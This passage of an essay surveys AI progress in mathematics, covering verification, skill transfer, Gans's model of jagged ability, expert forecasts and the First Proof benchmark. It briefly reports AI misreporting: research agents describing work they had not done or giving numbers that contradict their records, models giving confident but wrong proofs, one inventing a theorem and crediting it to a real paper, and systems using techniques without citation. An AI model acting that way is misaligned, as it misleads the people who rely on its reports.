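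Search of this kind needs a way to recognise a good attempt. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of success per attempt at each of two tasks, and only one task has a reliable checker. With 64 independent attempts at each task, the model has about a 73% chance of producing at least one good attempt. The checker can identify a good attempt at the first task, but if the model has to pick one at random for the second, its chance of picking a good one is still 2%. The first task can therefore look much easier to a user, even though both are equally hard for the model in a single attempt.

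Lean is the most reliable checker available for mathematics, and DeepMind used it in its search for proofs of Erdős problems. No comparable program exists for recognising a good definition, a clear explanation or a promising question.

### Does the skill carry over?

Practice on checkable problems would cause less unevenness if the skill carried over to everything else. Huan, Li and colleagues tested this by training the model Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone (*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, 2025). Reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers raised its average on four mathematics tests from 27.7% to 53.8%. Its average on tests of science, coding, planning and medical knowledge rose from 30.2% to 51.0%. (The paper prints 60.0%, but that does not match the four scores it lists.) On tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, the average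 rose from 45.7% to 53.2%.

Whether practising mathematics makes a model better or worse at other things can depend on how it is trained. Huan and colleagues also trained copies of the model to imitate a larger model's solutions to the same problems. The copies improved at mathematics, but their average score on the tasks that need little reasoning fell to 21.1% or 29.0%, depending on the style of the solutions.

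Nearly all those tests have definite answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) also included open-ended conversation. They trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 prompts each and varied both the prompts and the reward. They trained some copies on mathematics and others on conversation. For conversation, the score came from a reward model, which is trained to predict which replies people prefer.

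| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (coding) | AlpacaEval (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, program checks the answer | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Practising conversation gave the model 93% of the improvement on MATH500 that practising mathematics did, and about 60% on the harder AIME competition. Practising mathematics with checked answers gave only 45% of the improvement in conversation that practising conversation did. Skill carried over both ways, but much less from checkable to open-ended tasks. The study is only a rough guide to research, since the model is tiny by current standards, another language model judged the conversations, and writing a good reply is very different from choosing a research question.

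*OMEGA* (2025) tests skills closer to those used in research mathematics. It found that reinforcement learning helped a lot with harder versions of familiar problems, modestly with problems that combine several familiar methods, and hardly at all with problems that require a new approach. Since those mid-2025 results, stronger models have combined methods very well, as in the unit distance proof. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning, because AI companies publish little about how they train their best models.

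### A "growing chasm"

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. Their claim is about AI research, not mathematics, and their main evidence is an experiment that Kapoor and Narayanan ran with others.

In that experiment, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing for experiments. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers scored their papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

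The agents mostly failed through poor judgment. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Their AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both finished with more than half the money unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures occurred. Still, two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them.

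A larger test in the natural sciences had a similar result. Welleck (2026) reports in *Into the Unknown* that nine agents each wrote 15 papers following up research by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites older evidence about choosing questions. Reviewers judged a language model's research ideas more novel than researchers' own, but the advantage disappeared once experts had carried out both sets of ideas.

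These studies are good evidence of a gap, but not that it is growing. Showing growth would require giving similar open-ended tasks to successive models, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. Narayanan might also change his mind if skill carried over from games and code to areas where training data is harder to collect. When Ajeya Cotra asked him about this possibility in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he agreed that it was the kind of thing to watch for.

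Being easy to check is also not enough to make a task easy for a model. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper, and measured success with a score. The best attempts achieved only 15% of that paper's improvement. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's figures show its agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models, even though code is relatively easy to test.

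The difference between verifiable and open-ended tasks could explain why models are better at proving theorems than at building theories, but it can't explain why they prove one theorem and not another. All 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős have formal statements, so Lean could check a proof or disproof of any of them, but GPT-6 Astra settled only five.

### A formal model of jaggedness

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans presents a mathematical model in which ability varies even among tasks of the same kind. He represents each task as a point on a line and its correct answer as the height of a curve above that point. The curve is a Brownian motion, a continuous random path. Nearby tasks tend to have similar answers, and the variance of the difference between two answers equals the distance between the tasks.

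The AI knows the correct answer at certain points, which lie at random along the line with an average density of λ per unit of length. Between two known points it interpolates, which means that it draws a straight line from one answer to the next. For a task at distance *d* from the left end of a gap of length *L*, the expected squared error is

*d(L − d)/L.*

This is zero at both ends and largest in the middle, where it is *L*/4. If *d* is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap, its average is *L*/2 and the average of its square is *L*²/3. The average error over the gap is therefore (*L*²/2 − *L*²/3)/*L*, or *L*/6.

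Long gaps are worse than short ones, and a random task is more likely to fall in a long gap. Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on long spans. The average span they experience is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Dividing each average by 6 gives an error of 0.83 across the spans and 1.13 across the walk. Statisticians call this effect the inspection paradox.

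It is stronger when the points lie at random. The average gap is then 1/λ, but the average gap around a random task is 2/λ, exactly twice as long. With lengths still in metres, the results for two densities are:

| | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, 1/λ | 5 | 2.5 |
| Average gap around a random task, 2/λ | 10 | 5 |
| Error averaged over gaps, 1/(6λ) | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Error averaged over tasks, 1/(3λ) | 1.67 | 0.83 |

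Doubling the density halves all these numbers, so the average user still encounters twice the error found by testing each gap equally. The relative unevenness of the gaps also stays the same. Gans measures it by the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their average. For random points, the CV is 1 at any density. He uses this to explain why a model's test scores can improve while users keep running into surprising failures.

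More generally, the error averaged over tasks is (1 + CV²)/(6λ). If the points were evenly spaced, the CV would be 0 and the error would be half that for random points. Spacing the existing points evenly therefore helps the average user as much as doubling the number of random points.

Users can also gain from knowing where the gaps are. In Gans's model, an answer's value falls steadily from 1 when it is perfect to zero when its error reaches some tolerance *q*. A user who can't see the error for each task should use the AI only if *q* is at least the average error, 1/(3λ). At exactly that tolerance, such a user gains nothing on average. By Gans's formula, a user with the same AI and tolerance who could see each error in advance, and used the AI only when the error was below *q*, would gain about 0.34 per task.

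### How well the model fits mathematics

A line represents mathematics poorly, because a theorem in number theory may be close to some results in subject and to others in method. Gans restricts tasks to a line to get exact formulas. He argues that the inspection paradox also holds in higher dimensions, where random points divide the space into cells and a random task is more likely to fall in a large cell. But the exact error, including the factor of 1/6, depends on the line and the Brownian motion.

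Squared error suits numerical answers better than proofs, which are usually either right or wrong. Gans's model also assumes that an AI can only interpolate between known answers, whereas real AIs can reason their way to results far from any known one. Gans treats reasoning as an option that reduces the error at a cost.

Another problem is that error in Gans's model rises gradually with distance from a known point, yet GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture about exponents of networks and got nowhere with a very similar one. The model can explain this only if the two conjectures are further apart for the AI than they look to people. That may be true, but without an independent measure of distance, the same explanation would fit any surprising result. Gans does not fit his model to data on mathematical tasks, so its numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't predict any AI's error rate. A test would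 need to measure how far each problem is from results in the training data, and then check whether failures become more common with distance.

Some weaknesses probably don't come from gaps in knowledge. Many textbooks teach the method for long addition, but models still make mistakes with it, partly because of how they split numbers into pieces.

The model is more useful for connecting the stages of training to unevenness. Gans's basic version spreads known points at the same density everywhere, but he notes that uneven density would create regions that stay hard. Suppose the density λ is 0.2 everywhere, and training then doubles the total number of points by adding new ones only to the half of the line with checkable tasks. The density there rises to 0.6 and the average error falls from 1.67 to 0.56, while the error in the other half stays at 1.67, three times as high. A chasm like the one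 Kapoor and colleagues describe could grow this way without the AI getting worse at anything.

### Do scale and tools fill the gaps?

Gans concludes that jaggedness, by which he means relative unevenness, survives scaling. But in his model, increasing the density sharply reduces the number of failures by any fixed standard. Suppose a user can tolerate an error of up to 1.67, the average when λ is 0.2. By his formulas, about 38% of tasks exceed this limit at that density. Doubling the density reduces the share to 12%, and doubling it again reduces it to 1%. If users instead become more demanding at the same rate as the AI improves, the share stays at 38%.

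This may be why both sides of the dispute can find support in mathematics. Models fill the gaps on a fixed test, as OpenAI's scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 show. But when a test becomes too easy, people write a harder one, such as FrontierMath Erdős, and failures reappear.

Tools can close some gaps in ability almost completely, as short programs do for long addition. Better rewards can narrow others, as experiments with whole proofs and checked steps have shown.

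The best evidence against relying on scale alone is that some simple weaknesses, such as the miscounting that Dai and Fan measured, have improved very little. Mang and colleagues also argue that scale has not eliminated unsound reasoning. They gave leading models from 2025 32 problems on which their small model had reached the right answer only through unsound reasoning. Four of GPT-5's 29 right answers still had unsound solutions, but this was a much smaller share than the weaker o4-mini's 12 of 25.

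An earlier study, published in *Nature* in 2024 by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, was more pessimistic. It found that larger language models with more training to follow instructions still failed some easy questions, and were more likely than earlier models to give a plausible wrong answer instead of avoiding the question. The first finding has held up better than the second. Recent models still make simple mistakes, for example in counting, but GPT-6 Astra never claimed to prove a false statement when tested, which suggests that a more capable model need not be more prone to bluffing. Gemini 4 Argon did much worse on the same test, which suggests that newer models don't automatically improve in this respect.

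In Gans's terms, a company can either add known points everywhere or target the longest gaps. He calculates that targeting the longest gaps becomes relatively more worthwhile as the known points become denser. But a company can only target gaps it has found, and a weakness that people would never think to test for, such as trouble counting letters separated by section signs, may stay hidden for a long time.

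## How well experts forecast AI progress in mathematics

Nobody has a rule for predicting which problem a model will solve next, so people who forecast AI progress in mathematics rely mostly on past trends and their own experience with models. We can only check the forecasts they wrote down at the time, because people quickly forget what they expected. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, predicts that people will later tell stories in which the outcome "seemed obvious", and therefore records past reactions, from "interesting toys" in summer 2025 to "holy god" in early 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about people who denied that AI could do something and then, once it had, said nobody ever denied it. He says that he was wrong about AI too.

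### Daniel Litt's bet

Litt has made many forecasts with specific dates and revises them in public. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, that AI would not be able to write top-quality mathematics papers on its own by early 2030. He gave 3:1 odds, so he pays three times as much if he loses as he receives if he wins, and would break even on average if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding.

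*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms of a prediction market. The AI's papers must be in number theory and as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2025. The AI gets no detailed mathematical guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt decides who has won. In *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, a January 2026 Epoch AI podcast, Litt added that the AI must be able to do this regularly, so one odd counterexample to a major conjecture would not be enough.

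The unit distance proof therefore can't settle the bet by itself, but OpenAI's October release comes close. The release includes major results in number theory, and Leech and colleagues rated at least three of its results "Fields Medal level". The average cost per result was far below $100,000, even counting failures. Litt could still object to the writing, since Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), found that most of the papers, and perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts.

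Litt changed his forecast on the bet long before October. In the January podcast he called 25% "a little bit low" but stayed near it. In a February essay, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, he expected to lose, which implies a chance above 50%. An undated snapshot of Besiroglu's market shows 63%. Litt wrote that he had been poorly calibrated about what existing models could do, let alone future ones, and did not attribute the change to a new model. He thought his poor calibration had affected the mood of his earlier comments more than their content.

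This mistake is easy to make when ability is uneven, because a mathematician who tries a model mainly on their own problems sees only part of its ability. In the podcast, Litt said that models were not very good at algebraic geometry and number theory, the fields he works in, and that their ideas for open problems were almost always nonsense. He suspected that people in optimisation were getting more out of them.

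### His forecasts about famous problems

In July 2025, after AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Litt (2025) asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "clearly on the horizon" and answered "Obviously not." Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis 16 months later.

Litt made the remark to warn against reading too much into a contest where each problem takes about an hour and a half, when good research takes months or years. He also wrote that some or all of the remaining obstacles might disappear soon, or might already have disappeared. Even the day before the proof came out, it was not clearly close. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that someone at a dinner that evening asked him whether it was still several years away. He answered that one could no longer be sure of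 such things, and woke up the next morning to the news.

Litt's forecasts in the January podcast were more specific:

| Forecast in January 2026 | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will probably settle many "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year | It has settled hundreds of open problems |
| Tools for writing proofs in Lean will improve dramatically within a few years | AI has written formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis |
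| 15% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within ten years | Proved after ten months |
| At most one more Millennium Prize Problem solved within ten years | Two solved, both with AI |
| No Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI autonomously within ten years | People contributed to both solutions |

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, notes that mathematicians had solved only one by the start of 2026. The first one solved by AI was the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Aaronson reports that an OpenAI model showed in September that they can, at least if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The solution built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa,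 but people dispute who else contributed what. The last forecast in the table may still hold, though only because of the word "autonomously", since Alpöge also guided Claude on the Riemann hypothesis.

About one in seven events forecast at 15% should happen, so one such event doesn't show that the forecast was bad. But the early date makes this forecast look worse. If the 15% were spread evenly over ten years, the chance of a proof in the first ten months would be 1 − 0.85^(1/12), or about 1.3%. Litt had based his figure on mathematicians' attempts to adapt André Weil's proof of a similar statement about curves, and he told Epoch AI that progress in AI had not changed the figure much.

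He reasoned that the main obstacle to good AI research in mathematics was the same as in other jobs: models could not do work that takes a person six months. He therefore expected AI to become capable of mathematics research at about the same time as other long, creative tasks. He called it very unlikely that mathematics required anything more, but allowed that it might progress before other areas, as it has so far. In the year of the Riemann proof, expert reviewers rejected both papers that AI agents wrote in Kapoor and colleagues' experiment on open-ended AI research.

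Litt also listed signs that would impress him, such as an interesting new definition, a new theory, or a technique with no precursor in the literature. One of these may have appeared in October, when OpenAI's release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even slightly better approximate answers than current methods give is intractable. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked on the conjecture for many years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She wrote this on the first evening, about a paper she found impossible to read without AI's help, so a precursor may still turn up.

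In September, *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) took as a premise that AI will soon be robustly superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics. In January, Litt had only thought it very likely that AI would have advantages over people in many areas of mathematics within 15 or 20 years. The premise is not quite a forecast, and he notes that his proposals for universities require only a weaker premise. His August talk, *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026), likewise includes a year-by-year scenario to 2029 that he says is not a prediction. The September essay does forecast that the recent pace of progress will continue for another year, which has held true for the first three months.

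He has not entirely dropped the view that AI's abilities are jagged. In September he thought AI was still arguably worse than people at theory building, asking questions and exposition. But he advised universities not to reorganise around these weaknesses, because models improve faster than universities adapt.

### Riemann-Bench

Test results can mislead forecasters as much as personal experience can. For *Riemann-Bench*, Garre, Knutsen and colleagues (2026) at the company Surge AI asked research mathematicians for problems from their own work, which had typically taken weeks to solve. Two other experts had to solve each of the 25 problems from scratch and reach the same answer. The researchers gave models a Python interpreter and a search tool, set no limit on how long they could reason, and ran each model 100 times on every problem.

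The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, gave the right answer in 6% of runs, and GPT-5.2 did so in 2%. In April 2026, Garre and colleagues concluded that "research-level mathematics remains substantially beyond current capabilities". They thought further scaling and targeted training could bring meaningful progress, but that a more realistic near-term role for AI was assisting with specific subtasks.

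The conclusion was already too broad. Two months earlier, DeepMind's agent, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro, had settled nine statements of open Erdős problems. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that AI systems also got passing grades on seven of the ten problems in First Proof's second batch.

The 6% may be accurate, and it may well have risen since. Garre and colleagues cite 48% as a strong recent score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a similar test, and GPT-6 Astra has since reached 98%. But Surge AI keeps its problems private and tests models through its own service, so outsiders can't find out how a newer model would score.

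The 6% was a poor guide partly because it is an average over single runs. Ten runs could solve anywhere from under 10% to about 48% of the problems, depending on how evenly the successes were spread. A model with a low success rate can also produce important results if it tries enough important problems. OpenAI's October model fully solved about 5.9% of the problems on its list, almost exactly the top score on Riemann-Bench. Aaronson called the day of that release one of the biggest in mathematical history.

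### Trends and individual problems

People forecast some general trends quite well. In the January podcast, co-host Anson Ho extrapolated FrontierMath scores and guessed that models would solve nearly all of it by the end of the following year. Scores rose as he expected, though GPT-6 Astra reached 98% on Tier 4 earlier than he had guessed. Litt agreed that any benchmark of problems a person can solve in a few hours would soon be useless. He also correctly predicted that AI would settle many minor conjectures within a year.

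Forecasts about particular problems did much worse. One example is Gasarch's record on the Unique Games Conjecture. He writes in Computational Complexity that in 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, in 2016 he expected one by 2026, and in January 2026 he predicted one by 2046. He calls the last prediction literally right but really wrong, because he had been thinking of 10 to 20 years and the proof took months. A forecast that gives only a latest date counts as correct even if the proof arrives much earlier than the forecaster expected. Giving a probability for each period would have exposed the error.

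Knowing the overall trend helps little in predicting individual problems. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecaster who knew that OpenAI's model would solve 9.3% of its 4,000 problems, but not which ones, and gave each a 9.3% chance would have scored 0.093 × 0.907, or about 0.084. A forecaster who was certain that the model would solve none of them would have scored 0.093, which is nearly as good.

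Experts find it hard to guess even whether a conjecture is true or false. Greg Burnham, Epoch AI's other host, asked Litt how much to trust a specialist who is 80% sure how a conjecture will turn out. Litt said such opinions are only slightly better than chance. Gowers, who had worked on the Ramsey problem, had no firm view of its answer.

When a problem is solved also depends on where companies spend money. Aaronson reports that OpenAI used at least $15 million of computing on Navier–Stokes after learning that others were making progress. *A prediction on AI and mathematics*, an essay by someone who has thought since 2020 that superhuman AI mathematicians were fairly close, gives no exact date because the timing depends on who invests how much time and capital.

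Experts can predict when a problem will be solved if progress depends on one measurable quantity. Litt describes computational number theorists who work out how much computing a problem needs, then use Moore's law (the regular growth in computing power) to predict the year someone will solve it. He says they are reasonably accurate. Nobody knows how to calculate the amount of computing a model needs to find a proof that requires a new idea.

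Some general trends were also hard to forecast. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In January, Litt doubted that the tools then available raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two. In October, dynomight put the gain at around 50%. These are personal impressions of different models, but the two estimates are very far apart.

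A trend in average scores is also little help in predicting which company's model will solve a particular problem. In May, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude models were weaker at mathematics than their general ability would suggest, though the gap seemed to be narrowing. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Epoch's mathematics index, but two months later Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

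### Did the errors run in one direction?

Since 2025, most of the clear errors have been underestimates of how fast AI would progress. Litt, Gasarch and DeepMind's Luong, who thought in May that hundred-page proofs were still beyond the models, all made this mistake. Besiroglu may have too, since Burnham recalled in the podcast that Besiroglu had moved towards Litt's side of the bet just before the events that made Litt expect to lose. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the recent results have left most mathematicians shocked and disoriented, which suggests that they had not expected them.

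Mathematicians have sometimes overestimated progress on open problems. Gasarch's first forecast, in 2006, was too optimistic. According to Litt, many people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis soon after Weil proved the version for curves in the 1940s. The recent errors therefore seem to come from underestimating AI rather than from a general tendency to think that open problems will stay open.

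Some forecasts were too optimistic. AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall*, published the day after GPT-5.2's release in December 2025, said that all of mathematics would probably fall to AI eventually, though progress might still stall. A year later, models have solved far more than most mathematicians expected but still fail on most open problems, so the title was wrong if "about to" meant within a year.

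Claims about general ability are harder to judge. In late August, Schneier and Rafi (2026) wrote in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that models produced stunning results but were "nowhere near as capable" as experienced academic mathematicians. OpenAI released its 722 papers less than six weeks later. They were badly wrong if capability means solving stated problems, but Schneier and Rafi may have been right if it includes choosing questions and building theories.

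The record also overstates how often people were too pessimistic. When a model solves a famous problem, people look up who doubted that it would, but nobody looks up who correctly doubted that OpenAI's model would solve one of the roughly 3,600 problems it failed on. The pessimistic errors are also correlated, because someone who underestimates current models will be wrong about the Riemann hypothesis, Navier–Stokes and Unique Games all at once. These misses are good evidence that many experts shared one large error, but they don't show how far a forecaster should adjust the next estimate.

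### How near is a proof that P ≠ NP?

Computer scientists Aaronson and Lance Fortnow, who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Gasarch, have followed the same results but now disagree about P versus NP, the most famous problem in their field. The problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, where "quickly" means in a number of steps that is at most some fixed power of the problem's size. Both believe the answer is no, or P ≠ NP, but the question was still open in early December 2026.

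Aaronson's evidence is that AI has solved two problems he considers close to P ≠ NP. The first, Valiant's conjecture, is an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent, a number computed from an *n* × *n* table of numbers using the determinant's formula with every minus sign changed to a plus. The determinant can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that is at most a fixed power of *n*. Valiant conjectured that no fixed power of *n* is enough for the permanent. Researchers have regarded this as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another later that day.

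Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least about *n* to the power *c*(log *n*)^(1/3) operations, where *c* is a constant. The exponent grows without limit, so no fixed power of *n* is enough, but it grows very slowly. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, which is far more than this lower bound.

The second problem is about how many operations are needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices. This number grows roughly like *n* to a power called ω. The method taught in schools gives a power of 3, and in the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a faster one. An OpenAI model proved in October that ω is at most 9/4, and on 24 November OpenAI released a proof that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that many colleagues had been extremely confident ω was 2. He was most shocked that an AI could prove any lower limit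 above 2, because he had never expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. For the first time, he has a gut feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off.

Fortnow disagrees in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a blog post from December 2026. He sees no good approach to the problem and stands by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine." He holds this view despite knowing what AI can do. Gasarch mentions that Fortnow had Claude rewrite OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in a more readable form.

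Finding an approach is hard partly because mathematicians have proved that certain methods cannot work. Computational Complexity gives an example based on oracles, imaginary devices that answer certain questions in a single step. P equals NP with some oracles but not with others, so an argument that works whichever oracle the computer has can't settle whether P equals NP.

Aaronson and Fortnow count different things as evidence. Aaronson looks at progress on neighbouring problems, so he should become more confident if AI proves similar limits for ordinary computation, and less confident if AI companies try hard for several years to prove such limits and fail. Fortnow wants a plausible line of attack, so a partial result that avoids the known obstacles would presumably change his view more than a proof of another famous theorem.

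Both kinds of evidence have misled forecasters before. Aaronson's argument depends on the assumption that problems that look similar to experts are similarly hard for AI, but GPT-6 Astra proved one of two closely related conjectures about networks and made no progress on the other. The lower limit on ω may also have been easier than he thought. Fortnow's argument depends on experts recognising a promising approach if there is one, but they missed the simple technique behind Erdős problem 1196 for decades. Neither has given a date or a probability, so it will be hard to tell who was right unless a proof appears soon.

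## How to test an AI research assistant

Nobody can forecast which problems a model will solve, so a mathematician who wants to know whether it can help has to test it. When ability is uneven, a score on one set of problems is weak evidence about any other set. GPT-6 Astra passed seven of ten research problems in an October 2026 test, but a pre-release version had solved only two of Bloom's 68 conjectures in its main run. Exams work fairly well for people because people's related abilities tend to go together, so a student who does well in one algebra exam will probably do well in the next.

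An average score can also hide a model's weakness in one field. A model that solves 90% of problems in combinatorics and 10% in topology scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of both, which is 40 percentage points away from its score in either field.

Two projects from 2026 test models on problems that mathematicians care about for their own sake. First Proof uses questions that someone has already answered privately, while FrontierMath: Open Problems uses unsolved ones.

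### First Proof's pilot

First Proof tests AI models on questions that come up in mathematicians' own research. The answers are unpublished, so a model with internet access can't look them up. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published the first ten questions together with encrypted answers, which they unlocked about a week later. Each answer had a proof of about five pages or less, and most of the questions were lemmas from larger works.

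Abouzaid and colleagues warned that this first batch was not a benchmark. It had no marking scheme and too few questions. More questions are hard to get because a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable ones a year.

The organisers gave GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think one attempt per question, with no follow-up. Scientific American reports that the models produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only those for questions 9 and 10 were correct, and a nearly identical proof for question 9 already existed. The contributor of question 10 writes in Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that both systems used a published technique missing from her own solution, and neither cited it. Even when an answer is kept offline, the techniques needed to find it may be available online.

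OpenAI did better with an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, the model solved questions 9 and 10 over a weekend and later, "in our estimation", at least three more. OpenAI was still training the model at the time, so the total isn't the score of any single version. The Sociable, a news site, reported that OpenAI claimed six solutions and that mathematicians had found possible holes in at least one of the proofs. It also noted that human experts had worked alongside the model.

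The rules of First Proof's pilot excluded mathematical help from people, but the organisers did not enforce them or grade the answers. Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and that it could be hard to tell how much of the work people had done. The pilot therefore did not establish how many questions AI had answered or how much help it had needed.

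### The second batch

For the second batch, the organisers ran every test themselves and allowed only publicly available models. Each system had 24 hours to return solutions to ten problems without human help, and every problem had a known proof of at most eight pages (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026).

Thirty experts graded the solutions, which were labeled with random animal names instead of the systems' names. At least two experts read each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the expert was so sure a specialist could fix it that the correction wouldn't need checking.

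Only one AI company, OpenAI, agreed to take part. Its ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five of the ten problems with a single prompt for each. The other three entrants were harnesses, programs that call a model many times, split up the work and check the results. ProofCouncil, from a team in Zurich and Aarhus, did best, passing six. Errors in OpenAI's service stopped it from answering a seventh problem that ChatGPT alone had solved, and the organisers think it would plausibly have passed that too. A harness from UCLA passed five, and one from Princeton, which also had technical faults, passed one.

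The UCLA harness used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed the same five problems as ChatGPT did alone, but it cost 41 times as much ($4,799 instead of $117). ProofCouncil cost $3,186.

Before the test, the contributors had recorded how hard they thought their problems were. Six of them gave times that can be compared with the results:

| Problem | Time needed by people | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
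| Combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| Stochastic differential equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | Four to five months for two people | 2 of 3 |

The easiest problem for people was also the easiest for the systems, but otherwise the time people spent on a problem was a poor guide to how the systems would do. ChatGPT solved the lattice problem for about $11, while its contributors had worked on it for months, though that time included attempts at a larger conjecture. ProofCouncil's failed attempt at the metric geometry problem cost $951. On the same problem, ChatGPT invented a theorem almost equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it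 to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem.

The organisers noticed that systems did best when a problem resembled something in the literature. Richard Schwartz adapted his problem from his own published theorem about paper Möbius bands. He thought someone who didn't know the earlier proof might need years to solve it. Three systems solved it by translating that proof into the new setting, and none gave him proper credit. But resemblance does not reliably predict success. The von Neumann algebra problem also adapts a published argument, originally about groups, and no system passed it. On the stochastic equation, ProofCouncil took a different approach from the human one and proved a stronger intermediate result.

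Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed. Abouzaid told The FAS Current that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Another organiser, Lauren Williams, called grading them "kind of a painful, thankless task" (Howlett 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). Thirty experts met for two days to do it, which is about one and a half days of expert time per solution.

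*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten second-batch problems. An AI verifier accepted nine of the solutions, and the tenth was partial. First Proof's referees had also passed a partial answer to that problem, because even its contributors could not solve it completely. The grading relied on an AI verifier and the human solutions had been public since June, so Ansatz's perfect score is much weaker evidence than six passes from referees who didn't know whose work they were reading.

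### What ten problems can settle

First Proof ran a third batch in October 2026, with five systems and proofs of up to 12 pages. Each problem was solved by at least one system. The scores below come from *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, and the models come from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

| System | Models | Passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
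| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and four others | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
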